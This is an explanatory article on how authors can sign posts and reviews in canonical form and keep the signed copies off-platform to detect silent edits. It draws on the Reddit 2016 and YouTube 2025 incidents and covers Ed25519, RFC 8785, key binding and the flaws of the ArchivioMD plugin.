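# Signing posts and reviews and hosting them outside the platform, so that silent changes can be detected

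## How a platform can change a post, and what hashes and signatures do

Most posts and reviews on the web are stored in a database that one company runs. The platform (the service that stores posts and shows them to readers) holds the copy that everyone sees, and its staff and software can change, hide or delete that copy. A silent alteration is a change that the platform makes to published content without telling the author or the reader. Authors can make such changes detectable with a digital signature, a value that a computer calculates from the exact text and a secret key, and that anyone can check. The author signs the post and keeps the signed copy somewhere the platform does not control. The platform can still alter its own copy, but a reader who doubts that version can compare it with the signed one.

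### Reddit in 2016 and YouTube in 2025

In November 2016, the discussion site Reddit closed a forum devoted to "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory about a Washington pizza restaurant. Members of The_Donald, a Reddit forum for Donald Trump's supporters, responded with many abusive comments that named Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, by his username, spez. Huffman edited the comments. *Reddit CEO Apologizes for Editing Critical Comments Amid Pizzagate* (Yeung, 2016) quotes his admission of "replacing 'spez' with r/the donald mods for about an hour". The edited comments still appeared under the original posters' names, but they now insulted the volunteer moderators who ran the posters' own forum.

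Forum members noticed the edits when they looked at their own posts on a Wednesday afternoon, according to Business Insider's *The CEO of Reddit confessed to modifying posts from Trump supporters*. Reddit normally puts a small asterisk after the time stamp of an edited comment. Amelia Tait, in a report excerpted in *Reddit's CEO Edited User Comments* (2016), noted that no asterisk appeared this time, and that a Reddit user had ended up in court over comments on the site only two months before. The forum supported its complaint with an archived copy of the thread from before the changes, Flores reports in *Reddit CEO Admits He Changed Comments Critical Of Himself*.

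Huffman confessed in a comment and apologised at greater length on 30 November. He promised to limit his own access to posts, according to Engadget's *Reddit CEO apologizes for editing users' comments* (2016), and IBTimes UK's *Reddit vows to tackle platform's 'most toxic users'* (2016) quotes him as also promising to update the company's internal controls. He never said how many comments he had edited. He explained that any engineer with access to Reddit's production data could edit posts, and that he had done it before. Gizmodo Australia lists a word he swapped in 2009 and typing errors he corrected in thread titles on request. Nobody outside the company could tell whether other employees had done the same, because a comment edited without leaving an asterisk looks the same as an unedited one.

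In 2025, YouTube used an automated process to alter some of its Shorts (short videos, mostly for phones). The process sharpened creases in clothing, made skin smoother or more textured, and sometimes warped ears, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent*. On 27 June, a Reddit user posted screenshots comparing one video at different resolutions. In August, the musician Rhett Shull, who has more than 700,000 subscribers, compared the same clip on YouTube and Instagram and pointed to "an oil painting effect" on his face in the YouTube version. He worried that viewers would think he had used AI to make his videos.

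On 20 August, YouTube acknowledged that it had been enhancing creators' videos, according to PPC Land's *YouTube secretly uses AI to enhance videos without creator consent* (2025). Its creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, described an experiment that used "traditional machine learning" to unblur and denoise videos. The Atlantic's *YouTube’s Sneaky AI ‘Experiment’* (2025) reports that a spokesperson said the process did not use generative AI. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* (2025) reports that Ritchie promised an opt-out on 26 August. YouTube's help page *Video & audio quality enhancements* now tells creators that YouTube may enhance picture and sound automatically, and offers a setting that turns this off for future uploads but not for videos already on the site.

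In both cases, people caught the change by comparing the platform's version with another copy. Neither comparison was conclusive, because someone could have altered the archived thread, and Instagram processes videos too. Exact comparison works much better for text than for video. YouTube routinely re-encodes and compresses uploads (Tubefilter, *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts*, 2025), so the viewer's file differs from the creator's even when nobody has retouched it. Media files can instead use content credentials, which are signed information about a file's origin and edits.

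### What else a platform can do

A platform can interfere with posts in ways other than rewording a comment or filtering a video, and a signature works better against some of these than others.

| The platform... | What the author's signature does | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| changes the words | It fails to match the new text | The author's public key |
| attributes words to someone who did not write them | The platform cannot produce that person's signature | The person's public key, and the knowledge that this person signs their posts |
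| deletes the post | Nothing, if it disappears along with the post | A signed copy elsewhere |
| hides the post from some or all readers | Nothing | A signed copy elsewhere, and a look at what other readers see |
| backdates the post, or passes off an old version as the current one | Little: a signature on an old version stays valid | A third party's dated statement |
| shows different readers different versions (a split view) | It exposes any version the author never signed, but two versions that the author did sign both pass | A way for readers to compare what they received |

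Checking a signature directly reveals changed words and false attribution. Huffman's edits did both, since they put new words under users' names. Detecting the other acts also requires storing, dating and comparing copies. Split views, in which readers are shown different versions, are especially hard for a reader to notice because each version looks complete and plausible. The Atlantic could not establish whether YouTube was showing the modified videos to everyone or only to some viewers.

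### Hashes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f, each standing for four bits). Programmers check their software against published examples such as those in DI Management's *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3*. The text "abc" is three bytes long, and its SHA-256 digest is:

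`ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad`

Another test message, a string of 56 letters that begins "abcdbcdecdef", has this digest:

`248d6a61 d20638b8 e5c02693 0c3e6039 a33ce459 64ff2167 f6ecedd4 19db06c1`

A third message on the same list is about a gigabyte long, and its digest also has 64 digits. Anyone who runs SHA-256 on "abc", on any computer, gets the first value above. If a text editor adds a line break after the "c", the digest is completely different. Authors therefore first convert a post into a canonical form, the agreed sequence of bytes that everyone hashes.

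A digest can stand in for a text only if nobody can find another text with the same digest. *Hash Functions*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this requirement into separate properties. Preimage resistance means that nobody who has only a digest can feasibly find a text that produces it. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody who has a text can feasibly find a different text with the same digest. A platform would have to defeat second-preimage resistance to reword a post without changing its hash. For SHA-256, NIST puts the work at 2^(256 − L) tries, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the message's length in 512-bit blocks. A post of 512 plain English characters takes up 4,096 bits, or eight blocks, so L is 3 and the platform would need about 2^253 tries.

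Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same digest. The searcher can choose both texts, so the likely cheat is the author. An author who had such a pair could sign a mild review, later replace it with a harsh one, and show a valid signature for either.

Collisions must exist, because there are more possible texts than digests, but finding one in SHA-256 by blind search takes about 2^128 tries, or 3.4 × 10^38. The exponent is half of 256 because the searcher compares every text with every other. Hashing q texts gives about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^256. With q = 2^128 there are about 2^255 pairs, so the expected number of matches is one half and the chance of at least one is roughly 40%. A machine that computed a billion billion digests every second would need about ten trillion years to hash that many texts.

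These figures assume blind search, but a flaw in a function's design can reduce the number of tries needed. SHA-1, an older function with a 160-bit digest, has such a flaw. Finding a collision by blind search should take 2^80 tries, but NIST now rates the function's strength at less than 80 bits. NIST disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013, citing a published attack and the growing threat from brute force. An author who wants a signature to remain reliable in ten years has reason to pick a function much stronger than current attacks require.

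A hash gives no protection when the platform stores it. Suppose an author posts "abc" and the site prints the digest beginning ba7816bf underneath. The platform then replaces the post with the 56-letter string, runs SHA-256 on it, and prints the new digest, beginning 248d6a61, in place of the old one. A reader who recomputes the digest finds that it matches. Hashing involves no secret, so whoever can change the text can also change the hash beside it. The digest helps only readers who got it from somewhere other than the platform, or who can tell who produced it.

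### Key pairs and signatures

A signature ties the digest to a private key that the author has and the platform lacks. The author's software generates a key pair, and the author keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the private key generates signatures and the public key verifies them. The scheme depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one.

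RSA is one of the three techniques in NIST's 2023 revision of the standard. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the digest of a post is 4.

1. To sign, the author raises the digest to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Since 4^7 = 16,384 = 33 × 496 + 16, the signature is 16.
2. To check, a reader raises the signature to the power 3, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Since 16^3 = 4,096 = 33 × 124 + 4, the result is 4.
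3. The reader hashes the post, gets 4 as well, and accepts the signature.

If the platform rewords the post so that its digest becomes 5, the old signature still yields 4 and the check fails. To forge a new signature, the platform needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. With numbers this small, it can find 14 in a few attempts. Anyone can also factor 33 into 3 × 11 and calculate the private key from those factors. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 decimal digits, and their security depends on how hard it is to factor a number of that size. Real software also pads the digest in a prescribed way before signing. The other two techniques in the standard, ECDSA and EdDSA, use arithmetic on elliptic curves and have much shorter keys and signatures, but the reader still supplies the text, the signature and the public key and learns whether the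 signature is valid.

If the platform changes a post, it can therefore recompute the hash but not the author's signature. Copying the author's existing signature does not help, because a signature made for one text fails on another. A recipient can use a signature to demonstrate to a third party that the claimed signatory made it, as Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023) explain in the standard's abstract. This is usually called non-repudiation, and it also makes it hard for authors to disown signed posts they regret.

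Checking a signature is reliable only if the reader has the author's real public key. Just as a platform could replace a stored hash, it could generate its own key pair, sign the altered text, and present the new public key as the author's. The check would then succeed. Readers need evidence from outside the platform that a key belongs to a particular person, which is called key binding.

### Why the signed copy must also survive elsewhere

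If an author signs every post but stores the signatures only on the platform, the platform can alter a post and remove its signature. Readers would then see an unsigned post, and few would suspect a change, since most posts on most sites are unsigned. If the platform deletes the post and its signature, the proof that the post existed is also lost.

If a reviewer keeps an unsigned copy of a review on a personal website and it later differs from the platform's version, a reader can see that someone changed the text but cannot tell who. An archive run by a third party helps, but the reader then has to trust the archive, as anyone who relied on the saved Reddit thread had to.

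To combine signing with outside hosting, the author puts the post in canonical form, signs it, and stores the signed record outside the platform with a pointer to the public key. A reader fetches this copy, checks its signature, and compares its text with what the platform shows. The reader doesn't have to trust the host much, because editing the record invalidates the signature. The host can still lose or withhold the record, but the author can guard against that by keeping copies in several places.

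A mismatch between the signed text and the displayed post can occur even if the platform changed nothing. The author may have edited the post on the site and forgotten to sign the new version. A dishonest author could also post one text, sign a different one a month later, and accuse an honest platform of tampering. An independent timestamp makes this harder, since it shows that the signed text already existed when the post went up. But the author could still have sent the platform a different text from the one they signed. Only a receipt signed by the platform would prove what it received, and platforms have little reason to provide evidence that could be used against them.

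### What a valid signature never shows

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the content is true or that the signer wrote it. A restaurant owner can sign a glowing review of their own restaurant, and it will pass every check that an honest customer's review would. Anyone can also copy a stranger's post and sign it with their own key.

A signature also cannot prove that a human wrote the post. Signing works the same way whether the text came from a person or a language model, and a program with access to the private key can sign thousands of posts that no person has read. A thief who obtains the key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's.

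## Fixing the exact text and signing it

Suppose Ana Ruiz gives a kettle four stars out of five on a shopping site and writes "Boils fast. Our café has two." Her software signs the review as a sequence of bytes. To check the signature years later, a reader's software needs exactly the same bytes. If the text looks identical but differs in one byte, the check fails, and the reader cannot tell this false alarm from real tampering.

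Ordinary software often changes bytes without changing anything a reader would notice:

| What the software does | Bytes before | Bytes after |
|---|---|---|
| Saves "é" in the older Latin-1 encoding instead of UTF-8 | c3 a9 | e9 |
| Splits "é" into a plain "e" and a separate accent | c3 a9 | 65 cc 81 |
| Converts a line break from Unix to Windows style | 0a | 0d 0a |
| Replaces a straight apostrophe with a curly one | 27 | e2 80 99 |
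| Writes "&" as the HTML code for it | 26 | 26 61 6d 70 3b |

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows two spellings of "é", and programs that perform Unicode normalisation convert one into the other. Publishing software also changes text. WordPress, for example, stores the straight quotation marks that a writer types but normally displays curly ones. An article, unlike a JPEG image, has no single definite sequence of bytes. Its Markdown source (plain text with simple formatting marks), its web page and its copy in a news feed all differ, according to daxblogv2.pages.dev, a blog that signs its posts.

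Many web services exchange posts as JSON, a text format made of named fields. A program may write the rating before or after the text, with or without spaces between them. These choices change the bytes but not the review that other programs read.

The author and reader can keep the signed bytes unchanged, or they can agree on a rule that converts every harmless variant of the text to the same bytes. Such a rule causes false alarms if it ignores too few differences and lets real alterations pass if it ignores too many.

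### Keeping the signed bytes or rebuilding them

The simplest approach is to save the exact file that the author signed and leave it unchanged. Chris Cherry does this on a personal website and explains how in chrischerry.me's *Post Signing*. Each post has a JSON file and a separate signature file. A reader downloads both, along with Cherry's public key, and checks the signature with ssh-keygen, a standard command-line program. Cherry tells readers not to rebuild the JSON before checking it. But the signature will no longer match if a text editor adds a line break at the end of the file or a backup tool converts its line endings.

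A canonical form makes it possible to recover from such accidents. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman define one in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785. A program that follows their rules

- removes spaces and line breaks between fields;
- sorts the fields by name, including fields nested inside others, but leaves lists in their original order;
- writes numbers the way JavaScript does, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30;
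- writes characters such as "é" directly instead of as escape codes;
- encodes the result in UTF-8.

These rules remove differences in layout and field order, but they deliberately don't normalise Unicode. If a program splits the "é" in Ana's record into an "e" and a combining accent, the canonical form changes and the signature fails. Ana's software can normalise her text before she signs it, but every program must then preserve it exactly.

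Numbers and dates can also change when software reads and rewrites them. JavaScript represents whole numbers reliably only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991, and some platforms use larger post IDs, so software should store these IDs as text in quotation marks. Rundgren and colleagues show that a program that reads the time "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" as a date can write it back as "2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z", which is the same time in different bytes. They also forbid duplicate field names, because an attacker could otherwise add a second rating, of 1, to a signed record that already has a rating of 4. A checking program that reads only the 4 might accept the record while a website displays the 1.

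Signatures on linked data go further and are meant to cover a document's meaning instead of its layout. In JSON-LD, a form of JSON for linked data, a file called a context maps each field name to a globally unique identifier. If one site's "rating" and another site's "stars" map to the same identifier, software can treat them as the same field. Before signing a document, software converts it into statements, such as "this review has the rating 4", and puts them in a standard order. Longley (2024) describes the procedure in *RDF Dataset Canonicalization*, a recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

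Most documents are quick to process, but items without identifiers are hard to put in a definite order. In the worst case, the software has to solve the graph isomorphism problem, which means working out whether two networks have the same structure. An attacker can construct a document that takes unreasonably long to check, so Longley suggests that software may abort when it detects one. Some programs also convert "en-GB" to "en-gb" or the reverse, which changes the hash even though both name the same language.

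A more serious objection is that the context often sits on someone else's server. The developer of LibreServer, software for running one's own internet services, spent days trying to check signatures on posts from other social-network servers. LibreServer's *More on json signatures* argues that whoever hosts a remote schema gains "veto power" over whether other people's posts can be checked. Downloading a schema also reveals the checker's IP address, and on an unencrypted connection, someone can substitute a different file. The developer stored the common schemas locally but kept meeting unusual ones, and eventually gave up and turned off signature checks on incoming posts by default.

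A participant in a W3C discussion on GitHub in January 2025 likewise complained that a valid signature can fail because remote content is unavailable. Manu Sporny, an editor of the W3C's signature specifications, replied that this assumes the checker receives a context it does not already know. In another GitHub discussion, a critic argued that the checker has to trust all the contexts as well as the author's public key.

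A swapped context could let an altered review pass the signature check. Suppose a signed review lists "battery" under "pros" and "screen" under "cons". An attacker swaps the two field names and supplies a new context that swaps their meanings too. The underlying statements stay the same, so the signature remains valid, but a website that reads the field names directly now lists the battery as a drawback. A checker can prevent this by accepting only contexts it already has, but it will then reject legitimate posts that use other contexts.

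W3C's *Data Integrity EdDSA Cryptosuites v1.0* (2023) supports both linked-data normalisation and RFC 8785, so signers can avoid remote schemas by choosing RFC 8785. Authors who design their own record have little reason to take on the extra complexity of linked-data normalisation. Cherry puts each post in RFC 8785 form and serves those exact bytes, so a reader can normally check the file as it stands. If a tool has reordered the fields, anyone can recover the signed version with the canonicalisation program that Cherry publishes.

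### Choosing the fields

A signature protects only the information in the signed bytes. If Ana signs nothing but her text, the platform can leave her words intact and change everything around them. Each field in her record blocks a different trick:

| Field | Ana's value | What someone could do if she left it out |
|---|---|---|
| author | Ana Ruiz | Print another name above the review while the signature still matches her key |
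| subject | the kettle's web address | Move her praise to another product |
| rating | 4 | Turn four stars into one |
| rating_max | 5 | Present four out of five as four out of ten |
| text | her two sentences | Rewrite the review and keep only her rating |
| time | 3 November 2026, 09:15 | Present an old review as a new one |
| version | 1 | Confuse the order of two versions that she signed |
| format | review-v1 | Pass off something she signed for another purpose as a review |

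The maker's name and the model number or barcode identify a reviewed product more reliably than a web address, because the shop can put a different product at the same address. A reply such as "I agree completely" can be damaging under the wrong post, so its author should sign both the identifier and the hash of the post being answered. With the identifier alone, the platform could edit the earlier post and make the author appear to agree with something new.

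Ana supplies the time and version number herself and could lie about both, so neither replaces a third party's timestamp. A version number also helps only readers who know that a later version exists.

The signed record should leave out some information, such as the number of people who found the review helpful. That number changes legitimately every day, so if Ana signed it, the signed number would soon differ from the platform's count, even if the platform were honest.

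Existing systems sign very different sets of fields. Cherry signs twelve, including the post's address, both dates, a version number and a statement of whether AI tools helped with research or drafting. daxblogv2.pages.dev signs only the title, publication date and body. Someone could republish such an article at another address under another byline, and the signature would still match.

### Signing Ana's review

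Under the rules of RFC 8785, Ana's record becomes:

```
{"author":"Ana Ruiz","format":"review-v1","rating":4,"rating_max":5,"subject":"https://shop.example/kettle-2","text":"Boils fast. Our café has two.","time":"2026-11-03T09:15:00Z","version":1}
```

The record has 191 characters but takes up 192 bytes, because "é" needs two bytes in UTF-8. It would look the same on screen but take up 191 bytes in Latin-1, or 193 in UTF-8 with the accent stored as a separate character.

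Ana's software computes d = SHA-256(M), where M is the record's 192 bytes. Other people can use this 32-byte digest to refer to the record or to date it. The software then signs M with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme that Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017) specify in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*. The private key is 32 random bytes, the public key is 32 bytes, and the signature is 64 bytes, whatever the length of the message.

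Ed25519 works with points on a curve, and adding two of these points gives another point on the curve. For a point P, [n]P means the sum of n copies of P. All users share a fixed starting point B and a prime number L, slightly larger than 2^252. Anyone who knows n can calculate [n]B, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find a large, secret n from [n]B.

1. The software hashes the private key with SHA-512, which produces 64 bytes. After setting a few fixed bits, it reads the first half as a secret number s and keeps the second half as a secret prefix. The public key is A = [s]B.
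2. It hashes the prefix followed by M, reads the result as a number r, and computes the point R = [r]B.
3. It hashes R, A and M together and reads the result as a number k.
4. It computes S = r + k × s, divides by L and keeps the remainder.
5. It joins R and S, at 32 bytes each, to form the signature.

A reader has M, the public key A and the signature, and can therefore recompute k. The reader's software then tests whether [S]B equals R + [k]A. For an unaltered record the two must match, because

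[S]B = [r + k × s]B = [r]B + [k]([s]B) = R + [k]A.

Suppose the platform moves the review from kettle-2 to kettle-3. One byte of M changes, the reader gets a different k, and the equation no longer holds. To repair it, the platform would need a new S, which it cannot calculate without Ana's secret number.

Ed25519 does not use a fresh random number for each signature, so signing the same record twice with the same key gives the same signature. When Cherry signs an unchanged post again, both the JSON file and the signature are identical to the old ones.

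Josefsson and Liusvaara publish test cases for programmers. In one of them, the message is a single byte, 72, which is the letter "r". The public key is:

`3d4017c3e843895a92b70aa74d1b7ebc 9c982ccf2ec4968cc0cd55f12af4660c`

The signature is:

`92a009a9f0d4cab8720e820b5f642540 a2b27b5416503f8fb3762223ebdb69da`
`085ac1e43e15996e458f3613d0f11d8c 387b2eaeb4302aeeb00d291612bb0c00`

Another test message is 1,023 bytes long, and its signature is also 64 bytes.

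The author and reader must also agree on whether the signature covers the record or its digest. With one of the test keys, signing the SHA-512 digest of "abc" with ordinary Ed25519 gives a signature that begins dc2a4459. Ed25519ph, a variant that hashes the text with SHA-512 before signing it, gives one that begins 98a70222. The signatures differ, even though the key, text and hash function are the same, because Ed25519ph mixes its own label into the calculation. A program written for one variant therefore rejects signatures from the other.

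Developers can find such mistakes by working through examples with known answers at every stage. The *test vectors* from Trusted Shops, a company that collects reviews of online shops, let them compare the canonical bytes first, then the SHA-256 digest, then the Ed25519 signature. One example contains the German word "Straße" and exposes software that wrongly replaces the "ß" with an escape code.

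In Ana's signed record, the signature stays outside M because a signature cannot cover itself. Some formats put it in a field of the same JSON document, so the checker has to remove that field before rebuilding the canonical form.

### What ArchivioMD leaves out when it signs

ArchivioMD, a WordPress plugin by S. R. Bailey, automatically hashes posts whenever someone publishes or updates them, and also signs them if the site's owner turns signing on. It is designed to reveal alterations and does not block them. A technical note, *ArchivioMD* (2026), presents it as a tool for journalists and human rights groups who use cheap shared hosting, where the hosting company could edit their articles directly in the database. The plugin recommends Ed25519 for signing but supports several other methods, including one designed to resist quantum computers. It normally keeps its signing keys on the web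 server, and it can send hashes to outside timestamping services and public logs.

All its signing methods start from the same canonical message, with one item after another separated by line breaks: a version label, the post's ID number, its title, its slug (the short name in its web address), its text and its publication date. Before it adds the text, the plugin runs a PHP function called strip_tags, which deletes the HTML tags. The stored sentence

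`Read <a href="https://clinic.example/report">the report</a>.`

therefore becomes "Read the report." The link's address is inside the tag, so it disappears before signing. By this published rule, a hosting company could point the link at a forged report and the signature would remain valid. This is an inference from the rule, and not the result of a test on the plugin. *ArchivioMD* also contains the claim that any modification to the stored content invalidates the signature, but both statements cannot be true of an edit that touches only the tags.

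By the same reasoning, a host could also put a line through the word "not", replace a photograph, or wrap a paragraph in a tag that hides it in the browser. In one of the note's scenarios, a government orders a hosting company to remove a named source's account from an article. Deleting the account would break the signature, but hiding it with a tag would not.

The canonical message has no author field either, so on a site with several writers, the byline could be changed and the signature would still be valid. Another weakness is that line breaks separate the fields but can also appear inside them. A host could append the slug to the title on a new line, use the article's first line as the new slug, and keep the rest as the body. The canonical message would contain the same bytes, but the article would have lost its opening line. This trick would work only if the checker accepted a title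 containing a line break. Encoding the message as JSON prevents it, because quotation marks show where each field ends, and a line break inside a field appears as an escape code.

ArchivioMD can also raise false alarms. Under the note's instructions for independent checkers, a reader downloads the page, removes the tags, converts HTML codes into ordinary characters and trims spaces from both ends. The signing rule omits the last two steps. If the database stores "salt &amp;amp; pepper", the plugin signs the HTML code but the reader reconstructs a plain "&", so the signature fails even though the article hasn't changed.

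*ArchivioMD*, the plugin's directory listing, describes an optional feature that widens this gap. To trace copied articles, the plugin can hide a code in the displayed page by swapping synonyms, contractions and types of space. The stored text doesn't change, so the words on the screen differ from those the plugin signed. The program described in PyPI's *archiviomd-verify* takes its data from a public interface on the site rather than from the visible page, so a reader still has to compare the two.

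Another WordPress plugin, *Signed Posts*, has authors sign the full markup. The author finishes a post, chooses "Copy all blocks" from the editor's menu, and signs the copied text in a separate program. Each visitor's browser then checks the signature. The copied text includes the tags and link addresses, so changing a link should make the check fail. A harmless change could also make it fail, for example if a later version of the editor rewrote the markup when someone saved the post.

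Cherry avoids most of these problems by signing the body verbatim as one field of a JSON record. A valid signature still covers only the JSON file, so the reader has to compare its text with the web page. That comparison can ignore curly quotation marks and extra spaces because the signature has already been checked. Markdown is a good compromise for authors who want a format that is easy to compare. It writes link addresses and emphasis in plain characters and leaves out most of the layout code that publishing software tends to rewrite.

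### Images and other attachments

Signing an image's address does not protect the image, because anyone who controls the server can put another picture there. The author can add the hash of each file to the signed record instead. If Ana photographs her kettle, her record gains this field:

`"attachments":[{"alt":"Kettle with a cracked lid","sha256":"h","type":"image/jpeg"}]`

Here h stands for the 64 hexadecimal digits of the photograph's SHA-256 digest. If anyone changes the file, its digest no longer matches h, and if they also change h, Ana's signature no longer verifies. RFC 8785 keeps lists in order, so if there are several pictures, the record also fixes their order. The same method works for receipts, videos and PDF files of any size.

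One signature should cover the pictures, text and time. *Posting with credibility in Micro-blogging systems using Digital Signatures and Watermarks* (Pitsilis and El-Hadedy, 2016), a proposal for Twitter, describes the danger of signing only the text. If a user posts the same words twice with different pictures, an attacker can combine the text of one post with the picture from the other, and every part of the fake post will have come from the user. The proposal adds the time to the signed text, signs a digest of the picture, and links the two with a watermark. A single signature over a record like Ana's is simpler, and removing any part of the record makes the signature invalid.

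Platforms usually compress or resize pictures, so the version on the site will not match the digest. Ana has to keep the original file with her signed record. A reader can then check the original against its digest and compare it by eye with the picture on the platform. Ana should also remove any location data from the photograph before she hashes it, because removing it later would break the match.

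## Tying the key to a named author and deciding who holds it

Anyone can type "Ana Ruiz" into the author field of a kettle review and sign the record with their own key, so a valid signature does not show that the key is Ana's. If the shop also supplies her public key, it can change her rating from 4 to 1, sign the altered record with a new private key, and put the matching public key on her profile page. A reader who checks the altered review against that public key will find the signature valid.

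This attack is known as key substitution. Encrypted messaging services face it too, because users typically upload their public keys to a directory and download other people's from it, as the IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) explains. In December 2025, a developer who writes as Soatok Dreamseeker presented a key directory for the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. When a commenter asked why users couldn't just put their keys in their profiles, the developer replied that a server's administrator could substitute the key.

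The link between a key and a named author therefore has to come from outside the platform. A fingerprint, which is a hash of the public key short enough to print on a business card, is often enough.

### Where a reader can get the key

Ana can publish the key on her own website. W3C CCG's *Web DID Method Specification* describes a standard way to do this, called did:web. If Ana's identifier is did:web:anaruiz.example, the reader's software downloads the file at anaruiz.example/.well-known/did.json over an encrypted connection, confirms that the file contains the same identifier, and reads the key. The reader still has to know that the domain is Ana's and not a look-alike.

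With this method, the reader has to trust the companies that host Ana's site and manage her domain name. The specification leaves each site to control who can edit the file. Trust over IP's *Announcing Public Review of the did:webs Method Specification* (2023) warns that anyone who replaces the file can completely hijack the identity. If Ana stops paying for the domain, its next owner can publish a different key under the same identifier. PyPI (2025), the main download site for Python software, periodically checks for expired domains to guard against attackers who re-register them.

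The identifier did:web:shop.example:u:ana points to a file on the shop's own server, so the shop can swap the key as easily as it could swap one on Ana's profile page.

Ana can also put her key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to find a website's server. ArchivioMD, the WordPress plugin that signs posts, uses records like this one:

`_archiviomd._domainkey.example.com. IN TXT "v=amd1; k=ed25519; p=<base64-pubkey>"`

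An extension called DNSSEC protects such records with a chain of signatures. The operators of the DNS root vouch for the key of .com, the operators of .com vouch for the key of example.com, and whoever manages example.com signs the record. A reader can compare the key in the record with the one on the website, so a forger would have to change both.

That separation disappears if one company runs both the website and its DNS, as often happens with cheap hosting. Readers also have to trust the domain's registrar and the registry above it. *ArchivioMD* acknowledges that a powerful government might compel a registry such as Verisign, which runs .com. A mismatch between the two keys does not prove an attack, since the owner may have changed the key and forgotten to update DNS.

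Cross-links spread trust over several companies. Ana posts her fingerprint on her accounts at other sites and signs a statement that lists those accounts. The links must run both ways, because an impostor could sign a statement naming Ana's accounts, and a stranger could put Ana's fingerprint on his own profile to take credit for her reviews. A draft from the IETF (2025) uses the same reasoning for links between identifiers and domains, where a forger would need control of both ends.

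*ArchivioID*, a companion plugin to ArchivioMD, can display a link to an author's page on Keyoxide or Keybase, services that connect keys to accounts. The plugin checks only that the link is a well-formed HTTPS address, so someone still has to follow it to check the connection.

An established key can also endorse a new one. Chris Cherry signs posts with a key reserved for that purpose, and has endorsed it with an older key for PGP, a system for signing and encryption. Readers who already trust the PGP key can extend that trust to the new one. Newcomers gain less because, under the instructions on chrischerry.me, they download both keys from the same site, and anyone who controlled it could replace both.

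PGP users hoped that chains of endorsements, known as the web of trust, would let strangers identify each other's keys. The reader has to trust every endorser in the chain to have checked properly, but the standard never defined a proper check. For example, one type of endorsement stands for "some casual verification", which nobody ever defined, according to *OpenPGP Certificate Grammar* (Gallagher and Gillmor, 2026). Anyone could upload endorsements to the old public keyservers, as Valsorda describes, and attackers flooded some keys with them. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (anarc.at, 2019) reports that GnuPG, a widely used PGP program, responded by ignoring all endorsements from keyservers. Key-signing parties, where people meet to endorse each other's keys, have also become less common, according to the Linux news site LWN.

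Key binding often failed in practice on PyPI. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) counted 1,069 keys that had signed uploads over three years. About 30% were not on the major keyservers, and others had expired or had no identity attached. Only 36% could be meaningfully checked, and PyPI stopped supporting PGP signatures.

An institution such as a newspaper or university can confirm who Ana is and sign a certificate that links her name to her key. This suits a staff reporter better than someone who posts product reviews. The reader has to trust the institution to check carefully and never to give an impostor a certificate in Ana's name. The reader's software also needs a list of acceptable institutions, like the one C2PA has for media files.

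PyPI's replacement for PGP also relies on institutions. Its attestations are signed statements about a package's origin, and 17% of uploads in 2025 included one. They use short-lived keys tied to identities that PyPI already trusts, such as that of an automated publishing service. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?* argues that this makes keys harder to lose or steal. But the service that confirms a publisher's identity could impersonate that publisher. EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026) also raises the concern that such systems depend on a few large American providers.

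### Who can use the private key

A reader can detect a substituted key by comparing fingerprints from two sources. But if a forger has Ana's real private key, the fingerprints will match, and comparing them won't expose the forgery. Who holds the private key is therefore the most important choice in the arrangement.

| Where the private key is | Who can forge the author's signature | What the signature still protects against |
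|---|---|---|
| On the platform | The platform, and anyone who breaks into it | Changes to copies after they leave the platform |
| On a rented web server | The hosting company, and anyone who can read the server's files | Changes by other sites that republish the post |
| In the author's browser | Whoever supplies the signing page's code, and malware on the computer | Changes by a server that was honest when the author signed |
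| On a separate device with its own software | A thief who can unlock the device, and malware on it | Changes by both the platform and the hosting company |

If the platform holds the key, it can alter a post and sign the new version with an equally valid signature. Bluesky normally holds its users' signing keys, while users of Nostr, another social network, hold their own.

A separate device can be a spare laptop or a hardware token, which signs without releasing the private key. Malware on a connected computer cannot copy the key from a well-made token, but it may trick the owner into approving a signature on the wrong text, because most tokens have no screen large enough to show a whole review.

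### ArchivioMD's keys and the separate-machine remedy

ArchivioMD keeps its private keys in wp-config.php, WordPress's main configuration file, and publishes the public keys on the same website. An intruder who gets only the database cannot sign anything, but a hosting company can open every file on its servers, so it can read the key, rewrite an article and sign the new version as the site.

*ArchivioMD* warns that anyone who can read the file containing the signing key can sign arbitrary content. It defines a hostile hosting company as one with full control of the server's files, database and software, yet its threat table marks an investigative newsroom as protected against such a company.

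Any protection comes from the records that the plugin sends elsewhere. If the plugin recorded the original article's hash in a public log at publication, the host cannot erase that entry by stealing the key, so a reader can still discover that the text changed. But the host can sign its own version with the same key and log it, and the entry will look exactly like a correction by the newsroom. The log shows which version came first, but not who wrote the later one.

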